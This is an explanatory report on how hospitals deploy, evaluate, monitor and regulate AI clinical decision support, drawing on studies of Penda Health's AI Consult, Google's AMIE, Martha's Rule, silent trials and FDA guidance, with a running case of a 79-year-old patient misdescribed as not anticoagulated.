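The best-tested example of the third arrangement is AI Consult, a primary care tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and used by Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most of the patients.

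In the first version, the clinical officer had to click a button to get advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026) that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Clinicians tended not to request advice when a case looked familiar. This saves time if they are right, but if they are confident and wrong, they miss advice that might correct the mistake.

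The advice in that version was also less safe than Penda had thought. The company's own audit of 100 cases had found no unsafe output. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) report that a panel of physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records (7.8%). At that rate, an audit of 100 cases would find no harmful recommendations only about once in 3,000 attempts, so the two groups probably counted harm differently. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, however, clinicians fully removed a risk from their own first notes.

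Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to run in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes a field, such as the history or the diagnosis, and moves to the next, the model reads everything typed so far and returns one of three colours:

- Green, a tick, means no concerns.
- Yellow, a bell, means a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to open.
- Red, a pop-up, means a serious concern that she must acknowledge before she continues. She can still leave her decision as it is.

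*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how much depended on small choices. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Missing vital signs always triggered a red warning. At first, missing history did too, but Penda relaxed the threshold because nobody could have acted on all those warnings.

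Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Independent physicians, who did not know which visits had involved the AI, then rated the notes from a sample of the 39,849 visits.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Investigations | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
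| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult had prompted clinicians to write longer ones, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately well on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

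The warnings had little effect by themselves. In the first month, clinicians who could see them ended visits with a red warning unresolved about as often as colleagues whose warnings the software only logged. Penda then sped up the software, appointed respected colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to about 20% in the group that could see the warnings and stayed near 40% in the other.

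*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI.

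Reviewers in the trial also assessed 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts, the most serious warnings. They judged 918 safe or mostly safe and 42 unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The reviewers considered 716 of these responses unjustified, presumably in most cases because the clinician had done too little about good advice.

The effect on visit length is uncertain. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, but in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups. An increase of 3.4 minutes per visit would add almost seven hours of clinician time per shift in an emergency department that sees 120 patients a shift.

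A tool like this could have helped the 79-year-old without any additional records. A model that read "atrial fibrillation, warfarin stopped, not anticoagulated" in the team's notes would need only general medical knowledge to warn them to ask what had replaced the warfarin. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. In both cases the clinicians could check the tool's warning themselves, Njeri with a stethoscope and the night team by asking the daughter.

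The arrangement is weakest when the tool raises no concern. Korom and colleagues report that physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits that ended with a green tick for the diagnosis. The equivalent figure for treatment was 33.6%. A clinician who took the tick as approval would be wrong quite often, even allowing for strict raters. The tool can also check only what someone has typed. Some Penda clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, and Penda had to coach them to stop. In a resuscitation room, staff often have good reasons to treat first and write afterwards, so the warning would come too late.

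These studies also did not cover emergencies. The trial excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation and those too impaired to consent, and only 1.5% of its patients were over 55.

### When the AI should abstain

A system that abstains needs a rule for when to do it. Let *p* be the probability that its answer is right, *E* the cost of a wrong answer and *R* the cost of referring the case to a person, including the delay. Giving the answer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)·*E*. If the person always gets it right, referral costs *R*. The system should therefore refer when (1 − *p*)·*E* > *R*, which is the same as

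*p* < 1 − *R*/*E*

With a referral cost of 1 and an error cost of 20, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 95%.

| Cost of referral | Cost of error | Refer when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 80% |
| 1 | 20 | 95% |
| 1 | 100 | 99% |
| 5 | 20 | 75% |

The last row describes a time-critical decision, where waiting for a person is itself harmful. A hospital cannot use one threshold for every decision, because wrongly assigning a bed and wrongly giving a clot-dissolving drug have different consequences.

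Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong with probability *q*, the expected loss from referral is *R* + *q*·*E*, and the threshold drops to 1 − *q* − *R*/*E*. With *R* = 1 and *E* = 20 as before, a reviewer who errs in 5% of cases lowers the threshold from 95% to 90%. A reviewer who has only the same outdated letter and errs in 30% of cases lowers it to 65%. Referral is therefore much more useful when the reviewer can get more information.

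The rule works only if the system's stated confidence is accurate for the patient, and missing inputs make that less likely. In a hypothetical case, software gives each of 1,000 patients an answer with 96% confidence.

| Patients | Number | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines confirmed | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Medicines unconfirmed | 100 | 78 | 78% |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |

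The software is perfectly calibrated over the whole group, and it refers nobody because its confidence of 96% is above the 95% threshold. But all 100 patients with unconfirmed medicines should have been referred to a person. The software's 22 errors on these patients add up to a loss of 440, while referring all of them to a reliable reviewer would have meant a loss of 100.

Stated confidence is even less reliable when a language model has filled a gap in the record with a plausible value, or when values are missing for a new reason, as with the faulty lactate interface described earlier.

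Most hospitals would have too few patients with any given pattern of missing data to check calibration for that pattern, because ten inputs that can each be present or missing make 1,024 patterns. For the few inputs that matter most, a simple rule is safer. For example, if no recent source confirms whether the patient takes an anticoagulant, the software refers the question regardless of its confidence.

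For the 79-year-old, that rule and the threshold give the same result. On the invented figures used earlier, the chance that she was taking apixaban was 56% after the normal INR, which leaves 44% for "Not anticoagulated", far below 95%.

Abstention also fails if the screen stays blank, because a busy doctor can easily read a blank as "nothing to worry about". The screen has to show that the system has no answer, why it has none, and who now has the case.

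### The AI takes the history and a physician approves later

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text. Vedadi and colleagues built a version that may ask questions but not give individual medical advice. A second AI agent screens each reply and rewrites any that contains such advice. At the end, the system summarises the conversation and asks the patient to confirm the summary. It then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and a plan. A physician later reads both drafts alongside the full conversation. She can edit them and approve the message, or arrange to speak to the patient.

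The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job under the same restrictions. AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, while the two human groups asked about 40% and 52%. By an automated rating, AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the other group. The clinicians were not used to working by text or being barred from discussing a diagnosis, and the researchers say the results probably understate their ability.

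Physicians took about 40% less time to approve AMIE's work than to conduct a full text consultation, though the consultation times came from an earlier study. The saving is modest, since the physician still spends about 60% as long without ever meeting the patient.

It is less clear that the approval made patients safer. The overseeing physicians accepted AMIE's message, often after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians judged that the edits lowered the quality of the diagnosis in 21.7% of scenarios and improved it in 6.7%. They rated the overseer's final decision favourably in half of AMIE's cases. When they did not, it was usually because they thought the overseer had edited the notes badly. This is a high *r* in the error formula used earlier, meaning that people spoiled correct advice. A reviewer who has only a transcript may have little to add to a good draft.

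Few emergencies suit this arrangement. The 79-year-old cannot type, and a text interview will not reveal a weak arm or a bruise behind the ear. Delay is the larger problem. If the physician starts the review after 40 minutes and takes nine minutes to approve it, a bleeding patient has waited 49 minutes for a decision. The guardrail could also block urgent advice, because the study's definition of medical advice includes referrals and other interventions tailored to the patient. Read strictly, that covers telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. The overseeing physicians commonly added missing escalations to both AMIE's notes and the humans' notes.

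The method looks more useful for people with minor problems who would otherwise wait without anyone asking them questions. Even for them, certain answers would have to trigger an immediate call to a nurse, without prior approval.

### Escalation under a fixed rule

A fixed rule requires clinicians to ask for help whether or not they realise they need it. For example, the night team might have to phone the on-call pharmacist before giving a clot-dissolving drug to a patient with atrial fibrillation whose current medicines nobody has confirmed. Penda's experience with the button suggests why this is an advantage.

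The choice of reviewer matters as much as the rule. People often make the same errors, so a second doctor who reads the same summary could well repeat the first doctor's mistake. A pharmacist is more likely to know that a normal INR does not rule out apixaban, and may have access to dispensing records. The reviewer should hear the question before the software's answer, for the same reason the treating doctor should.

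Senior time limits how many cases a rule can send. If *N* patients arrive in a shift, the rule flags a share *f* of them and each review takes *t* minutes, the reviewer needs

*N* × *f* × *t* minutes

Suppose one senior clinician spends five minutes reviewing each flagged patient. If 25% of 120 patients are flagged, the 30 reviews take 150 minutes, about a fifth of a twelve-hour shift. If 10% are flagged, the 12 reviews take 60 minutes, a twelfth of the shift.

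The average does not show how long patients wait when several are flagged at once. If four flagged patients arrive together and each review takes five minutes, the fourth waits 15 minutes for her review to begin, and longer if the senior clinician is busy with a resuscitation. A case that needs a phone call will probably take longer than five minutes to review.

Flagging fewer patients saves time but misses more errors. Suppose that the software's advice is dangerously wrong for 6 of the 120 patients, and that the broad rule flags five of them and the narrow rule flags four. The broad rule then takes an extra 90 minutes of senior time to find one more error. That might be justified, but the senior clinician would otherwise have spent those 90 minutes treating patients, some of them very ill.

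A rule can also make people less careful. The treating doctor may assume the pharmacist will catch any mistake, while the pharmacist assumes the doctor has already checked the facts. It helps to give the reviewer a specific question, such as "What else could she be taking?", instead of requesting general approval. The rule must also cover what happens when nobody answers the phone.

### Calls from patients and families

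Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in a London hospital. Her parents had raised concerns that staff did not act on, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* describes the scheme that followed her parents' campaign. Staff ask patients and families about the patient's condition at least once a day, using a structured approach. Patients and relatives can call for an urgent review if they think staff are not responding to a deterioration, and staff can also ask a different team for a review.

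The Martha's Rule helplines received 12,301 calls between September 2024 and February 2026, 72% of them from families and carers (Luck, *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule*).

| Calls, September 2024 to February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All calls | 12,301 |
| Concerned acute deterioration | 4,047 |
| Led to a change in treatment | 1,786 |
| Led to a potentially life-saving intervention, such as a transfer | 534 |

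About one call in 23 led to an intervention of the last kind. If each call took half an hour to assess, staff would spend between 11 and 12 hours per intervention, which seems worthwhile. Many of the other calls were also useful. Almost 3,000 dealt with clinical problems such as delayed medicines or tests, and 3,054 with communication or discharge planning.

The figures do not show how many lives the scheme saved, because there is no comparison group. The usual team might have transferred some of these patients an hour or a day later, and some would have survived the delay.

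Staff used the helplines too. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* reports 1,781 calls from staff, of which 61% helped identify acute deterioration. The share for all other calls works out at about 28%. Clinicians are probably better at recognising deterioration, or call only when they are fairly sure. Martha's parents attribute trained staff's need for a helpline to hierarchy, poor communication and some doctors' resistance to challenge, all of which could also weaken a fixed escalation rule.

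Most of these results come from patients already admitted to a ward. The scheme now covers 221 inpatient sites, and NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* announces that it will extend to every emergency department by March 2028. A pilot in seven hospital trusts between September 2025 and March 2026 needed no extra clinical staff and produced only 69 calls, about ten per trust. Some of those patients went to surgery or intensive care, but there were too few calls to show how well the scheme works in a crowded department.

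People can use the helpline only if they know about it. In a September 2025 survey of 2,047 people, 32% had heard of Martha's Rule, and people with more education were four times as likely to know of it. An interim evaluation found barriers for isolated people, older adults, people with cognitive impairments and people who have trouble with the language. Patients in these groups often have the least complete records.

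The 79-year-old is too confused to call anyone. Her daughter could call, and she might notice that her mother is drowsier than an hour ago before any monitor shows a change. But she has no reason to call about the medicines, because she has never seen the summary. A nurse could fix this in 20 seconds by reading the summary back to her, as AMIE does: "We've written that your mother takes no blood thinners. Is that right?"

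### What can start before the review

Any of these reviews can do more harm than good if the team stops treatment until the review is finished. The team can avoid most of that harm by sorting actions by whether each would be right whichever patient history turns out to be true, and whether it can be undone.

| Action for the 79-year-old | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CT scan of the head | Now | She needs it whether or not she takes an anticoagulant |
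| Blood sample for an apixaban test | Now | It does little harm, and the result may still be useful later |
| Hold any further anticoagulant doses | Now | The team can restart them once it knows more |
| Ask the daughter about new tablets | Now | It takes a minute and could settle the question |
| Drug that reverses an anticoagulant | After the scan and a short review | It can cause clots, but a bleed may grow while the team waits |
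| Clot-dissolving drug | After the review | Nobody can undo a bleed that it causes |

Software could safely prompt the first four actions on its own, since an unnecessary prompt does little harm. It should not be able to write "Not anticoagulated" and thereby allow the last action.

Reversing anticoagulation is the hard case because both waiting and acting can do serious harm. Assuming that the patient is anticoagulated is cautious when the team is considering the clot-dissolving drug, because they would then withhold it. When they are considering reversal, the same assumption leads them to give a drug that could cause a stroke in a woman with atrial fibrillation who may not be taking an anticoagulant. The hospital therefore needs a time limit as well as a reviewer. If the scan shows bleeding, the doctor phones the senior clinician and the pharmacist at once. If neither has answered within,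 say, ten minutes, the doctor decides using the information available.

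## What hospitals check before and after they introduce a system

If the night team spots the mistake in the 79-year-old's summary, they correct only that summary. To find out whether other patients' summaries contain the same mistake, the hospital has to compare many outputs with what later turned out to be true. It can start doing this before any clinician sees the software.

A hospital can't leave these checks to the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices by early December 2025. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that researchers who reviewed them found only three that anyone had evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission. A hospital also can't rely on a product's popularity, as the first version of Epic's sepsis model showed. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to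 save money* reports that researchers at Yale found huge differences in performance when they compared six early-warning systems.

### Whether the inputs arrive in time

Developers often train models on finished records, which include results that came back hours after the decision. A hospital can check what data its own software will have by taking a few hundred recent patients and logging which inputs existed at the minute the software would have run. The figures below are invented.

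| Input | In the finished record | 20 minutes after arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100% | 100% |
| Vital signs | 99% | 96% |
| Creatinine | 85% | 12% |
| Medicines confirmed by a recent source | 70% | 25% |

A clinician who sees one blank field assumes that this patient's record contains little information, but the log might show that every request to the pharmacy system fails after 8 p.m. The hospital could then fix the fault or at least warn staff about it.

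Recorded data can also be wrong. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers*, Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026) left out cases from before their hospital group's coding of intensive-care stays became more reliable in 2024. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how a British hospital trust found gaps while introducing fracture-detection software and turned them into a checklist for later projects. Other AI projects in the trust have used the checklist, but that is not independent validation.

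### Running the system with its output hidden

A silent trial can expose faults that no single case would reveal. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis (kidney swelling caused by a blockage) in infants. Its area under the curve had been 0.90, but on live patients it was 0.50, no better than chance. The team found that the patients' ages and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, and that the images came in a different format. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

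Besides accuracy, a silent trial can measure prediction delays, missing inputs, and how often the model runs on patients it was not built for, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*.

The trial has to be large enough to measure the error rate among patients with the worst records. Suppose a department sees 240 patients a day and 5% of them arrive with medicines that nobody can confirm. That is 360 such patients in a 30-day month. If the summary is wrong for 20% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 24%, which is precise enough to act on. But a pharmacist has to find out what each of the 360 was really taking, which takes 60 hours at ten minutes per patient.

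A silent trial measures *a* in the error formula, which is how often the AI is wrong. It doesn't measure *c* or *r*, because nobody can accept or reject the AI's output. Correct warnings also go unseen during the trial, which is hard to defend once the hospital has good evidence that the warnings help.

### Choosing a threshold that staff can keep up with

The silent trial also shows how many alerts each threshold would have produced. In an invented example, a department treats 1,200 patients, 36 of whom have sepsis, over ten shifts. Each alert takes three minutes to assess, and the nurse responsible can spare 45 minutes a shift, which is enough to assess 15 alerts.

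| Threshold | Alerts in ten shifts | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts staff can assess | Sepsis cases staff reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 323 | 32 | 150 | About 15 |
| Medium | 143 | 27 | 143 | 27 |
| High | 53 | 18 | 53 | 18 |

The low threshold flags the most cases, but staff reach only about 15 of them if they assess alerts in no particular order. The medium threshold does much better with the same nurse. If the night shift has half as much time, its best threshold may be different.

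A nurse cannot work this out from her alerts, because she sees the false alarms but not the patients with sepsis who fell just below the threshold. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation of software that prioritises chest X-rays, in which the team used the silent phase to choose settings and prepare the safety documents.

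### Showing it to a few people first

NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, runs new tools in the background for months before showing live alerts to a small group of physicians. For a tool that suggests dangerous conditions that an emergency patient might have, a few physician leaders would judge whether the alerts are accurate, timely and relevant, its chief health informatics officer says in TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*.

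This is the first chance to see how people respond to the advice. Physician leaders are probably not typical, though, because they know they are testing something and may have more time than a junior doctor at three in the morning. A hospital would learn more by introducing the tool ward by ward in random order, so that wards still waiting serve as a comparison. This takes little extra effort if the hospital already planned to stagger the introduction.

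### What to measure, and why overrides are not enough

Once the tool is in general use, the hospital needs measures that match the ways it can fail.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy by completeness of record | Compare outputs with facts established later, separately for patients with and without confirmed medicines |
| Accuracy by patient group | Make the same comparison by age, language and whether the patient has a regular doctor |
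| Wrong advice accepted, right advice rejected | Save the clinician's first answer, the advice and the final decision, then establish what was right |
| Time to action | Measure from the advice to the treatment, and count the patients for whom nobody acted |
| Errors in AI drafts | Compare the unedited draft with both the signed record and the original sources |

Many of these checks need a person to establish the correct answer, which takes a lot of work. Software can count overrides automatically, but the same count can mean opposite things. For example, suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 two-way recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and clinicians at each hospital override 200.

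| | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 110 | 120 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 190 | 280 |

Both hospitals have an override rate of 20%, but Hospital B makes more than twice as many errors. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies. Four of them reported override rates, which ranged from 12% to 38%. Readers cannot tell from those rates alone whether clinicians were careful or stubborn. Only three of the 50 studies reported how long decisions took.

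Counts of edits have the same weakness, as the children's discharge papers showed. To find the errors that reviewers miss, the hospital has to keep the AI's original draft. If the record system saves only the signed version, nobody can tell later which errors the doctor removed, missed or introduced.

Averages can also hide a decline. Suppose the software is right for 96% of patients with good records and 90% of patients without them, who make up 5% of the total. If its accuracy for the second group falls to 60%, overall accuracy drops only from 95.7% to 94.2%. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes the same point about single hospitals and generations of equipment.

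A system can become less accurate over time, a problem known as drift, even when nobody changes its software. At the University of Pennsylvania, an algorithm prompted cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients at high risk of dying. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it became seven percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the algorithm, told KFF Health News that it failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. A doctor who gets no prompt has no sign that one is missing, and the problem was found only through a routine technical check.

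Vendors also revise language models often. Holly Wiberg, who studies operations research at Carnegie Mellon University, told TechTarget that hospitals should monitor these tools continuously instead of evaluating them once.

### When a good alert looks like a false alarm

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. In a silent trial, 60% of its alerts are right. The hospital then switches the alerts on, and early treatment prevents 40 of the 60 deteriorations. The records now show 20 deteriorations among 100 alerts, so the model appears to be right only 20% of the time, even though its predictions have not got worse. An analyst who mistook the drop for drift might switch off a system that was helping, or retrain it on records that make these patients look low-risk.

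Live sepsis alerts can also inflate a model's measured performance, because they may prompt clinicians to place the orders that are later used to classify a patient as having sepsis. The two effects shift measured performance in opposite directions, so a steady figure doesn't prove that the model is still working well.

The most reliable remedy is to log some alerts, chosen at random, without showing them, as Penda did for half its clinicians. Staff may well object to withholding alerts about conditions that can kill within hours. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should evaluate an AI tool like any other intervention, by measuring its effect on patients, in randomised trials where possible. The problem hardly arises for the 79-year-old's summary, because later treatment can't change whether she had apixaban in her blood when the software wrote the sentence.

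### Searching past visits for missed diagnoses

Monitoring an AI system finds errors only in the cases somebody checks, so hospitals can also start with patients who did badly and review their earlier care. Marks and colleagues used two automatic triggers to select emergency visits for review: the patient went home but needed admission within 72 hours, or went to an ordinary ward but needed intensive care within 24 hours. Two emergency physicians read each of 288 such records from nine Massachusetts hospitals and found a missed opportunity for a correct or timely diagnosis in 39 (13.5%).

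One reviewer would need 24 hours to read all the records, at a median of five minutes each. Six language models then screened the same records. Screening would have cut physician review to 12.2 hours while still finding more than 80% of the missed diagnoses.

That saving is probably optimistic. It combines results from the best model for each group of patients, Claude Sonnet 4 for the returns and GPT-5 for the moves to intensive care. The researchers also chose the cut-off scores on the same cases they used to calculate the saving. A hospital would have to choose a model and a cut-off beforehand, and would probably save less. Even at 80% sensitivity, up to seven of the 39 cases with a missed diagnosis would go unread.

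The models' results also show why agreement with doctors is a poor test. GPT-5 mini agreed with the physicians most closely, scoring 0.75 on a measure that corrects for chance, but it identified only 10 of the 39 missed diagnoses when asked for a yes or no. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed least, at 0.31, and identified 28. Most of the records contained no missed diagnosis, so a model could agree with the doctors nearly all the time by answering "no". Which model a hospital should prefer depends on how many reviewer hours it has, as with alert thresholds.

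The second trigger would have flagged the 79-year-old's visit if she had gone to a ward and then bled badly enough to need intensive care that day, but it would have missed a patient who died at home. The reviewers also asked about missed diagnoses of any cause, so a hospital would have to look up what the software had displayed to learn whether AI contributed.

### Incident reports

Staff reports can reveal problems that no one thought to measure, provided staff realise that the software was involved. *Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post-Launch Control* recommends a named owner for each tool and a visible way for clinicians to flag an output. Someone then has to compare the reports, because one nurse's complaint about a wrong medication list looks minor, but six in a month, all about patients who arrived at night, point to a problem with the pharmacy connection.

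An investigator also has to be able to reconstruct what happened. By the next morning the family doctor's record may have arrived, and the software may produce a correct summary if someone runs it again. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* therefore recommends that hospitals keep the software version, the relevant inputs and the output, along with the clinician's interpretation when the output materially affected care. It also recommends giving patients a way to report problems. The 79-year-old's daughter could report one only if somebody told her that software had written the summary.

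### When to switch it off

Hospitals can agree on a stopping rule more easily before launch than when staff are already arguing about how serious a problem is. Suppose a pharmacist checks 50 random summaries a week and normally finds serious medication errors in two of them. The hospital decides to suspend the summaries if she finds such errors in six or more of the 50.

| True error rate | Weeks in which the rule triggers |
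|---|---|
| 4% (normal) | About 1 in 70 |
| 8% | About 1 in 5 |
| 15% | About 4 in 5 |

The rule rarely triggers by mistake and detects a large rise quickly, but it is slow to detect a doubling, for which the hospital would need to add up several weeks of counts. Some events, such as a failed laboratory connection or an untested update, should stop the software without any counting.

Someone on duty also needs the authority to act on the rule. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* says that hospitals should decide in advance who may authorise, pause or withdraw a tool. There is little agreement on what should prompt these decisions. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* says that which measures should trigger action, and how to check calibration when outcomes are rare or arrive late, are still open questions.

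Switching a system off, or losing it in an outage, is dangerous if staff depend on it. ONC, the US government's health technology office, publishes guides on making electronic record systems safe and resilient, but there is little evidence on outages of AI tools in particular. Software that keeps running on data that has stopped updating is worse than a complete failure because it is less obvious, which is a reason to show the time of the last update on every screen. Staff need another way to do the job, such as a paper triage form, and practice in using it. When the system comes back, it should not send out hours-old alerts about patients who have since moved or gone home.

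### How many hospitals do this

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals surveyed said they used predictive AI built into their electronic records. The table shows ONC's figures on local evaluation at those hospitals.

| Check on the hospital's own data | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

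In 2023, 61% of hospitals using predictive AI models had checked accuracy locally and 44% had checked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 survey but also counted hospitals whose models are not connected to the record. It found that 46.7% carried out all three checks for most or all of their models, while 32.6% carried out none of the three that widely. Of that 32.6%, 28% were already using generative AI.

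41% of independent hospitals evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in a multi-hospital system.

These answers come from whoever knew most about each hospital's information technology, and about half of hospitals did not reply. "Evaluated for accuracy" could mean a six-month silent trial or one look at a vendor's dashboard. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted that any American health system could validate an algorithm once it was in clinical use, KFF Health News reported in January 2025. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked in the same report whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

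The evaluation questions were also about predictive models, not AI summaries. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI and 33% used AI to summarise charts for nursing handovers. The paper gives no figures on local testing, so it is unclear how many hospitals have checked the kind of software that misled the 79-year-old's team.

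None of the 12 studies in a review of clinical AI in use reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians after launch, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". That goes further than the finding, because a paper can leave out something the hospital does, particularly if the researchers wrote it soon after launch or focused mainly on accuracy. If every hospital had such oversight but only one paper in ten mentioned it, all 12 papers would omit it 28% of the time.

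The gap could still be real, because a data team can track accuracy every month without involving any clinician. The review therefore does not contradict the survey. Evans (2026) found that none of the frameworks for developing and evaluating such tools included a role for health professionals in monitoring after launch. Saleem and colleagues also found weak plans for monitoring drift in emergency departments.

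### Guidance and certification

In June 2025, the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025). They released guidance that September. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, reports that the guidance is not binding and covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, safety event reporting, and risk and bias assessment. The guidance also recommends policies on local validation and monitoring, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*.

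In May 2026 CHAI released more detailed playbooks, written with help from more than 150 people from over 100 organisations (Pennic, 2026). In June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate in the responsible use of AI (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026).

The certificate covers the organisation's governance and does not assess individual AI products, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out. A hospital could therefore earn it while one of its tools still wrote "Not anticoagulated" about patients with missing pharmacy records, although a certified hospital should be more likely to find out. The certificate is too new to know whether this is true in practice. Because it is voluntary, the hospitals that check their software least may be the least likely to apply.

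## Who is responsible when AI advice in an emergency is wrong

In the United States, whether a regulator checks decision support software depends partly on how much time its users have. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains which products count as medical devices. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, software escapes device regulation if it meets all four of these criteria:

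1. It does not process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options to her. The FDA excludes software that gives a specific diagnosis or tells her what to do.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

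### How the FDA treats urgent decisions

The FDA used to hold that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), explains that the agency has dropped this reading but still considers urgency under the fourth criterion, because a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the advice.

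The move changes nothing for a sepsis alert, which the FDA still treats as a device. It matters more for software that offers a single answer, which fails the third criterion. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software for urgent decisions cannot use this concession because it fails the fourth criterion. In the agency's example, the concession can cover a program that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one recommended course of care, but not one that does the same for acute back pain after an injury, because the patient may need immediate treatment.

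The FDA never defines "time-critical", and its examples do not suggest a clear limit. Predicting a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours counts as time-critical. So does predicting from daily readings that a patient with heart failure will need hospital care, though that example gives no time frame. But a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can stay outside device regulation.

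It is also unclear whether the FDA would regulate the 79-year-old's summary as a device. The FDA lists patient summaries and medication reconciliation among the functions that can go unregulated. But it treats software as a device if it uses a radiologist's score of a suspected stroke patient's scan to indicate whether to start a particular drug, and the words "Not anticoagulated" in a summary could influence a very similar decision. Much depends on how the developer describes the software's intended use. A company could sell a general tool for summarising records without ever mentioning emergencies, and emergency doctors could still use it every night.

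The FDA recommends that software intended to meet the fourth criterion show what is unknown about the patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. A note that nobody had retrieved the pharmacy record would do this. But the recommendation is for developers who want to stay outside device regulation. The guidance does not cover what a device must display, so it leaves open whether software for urgent decisions must show these gaps, even though its users have the least time to look for them.

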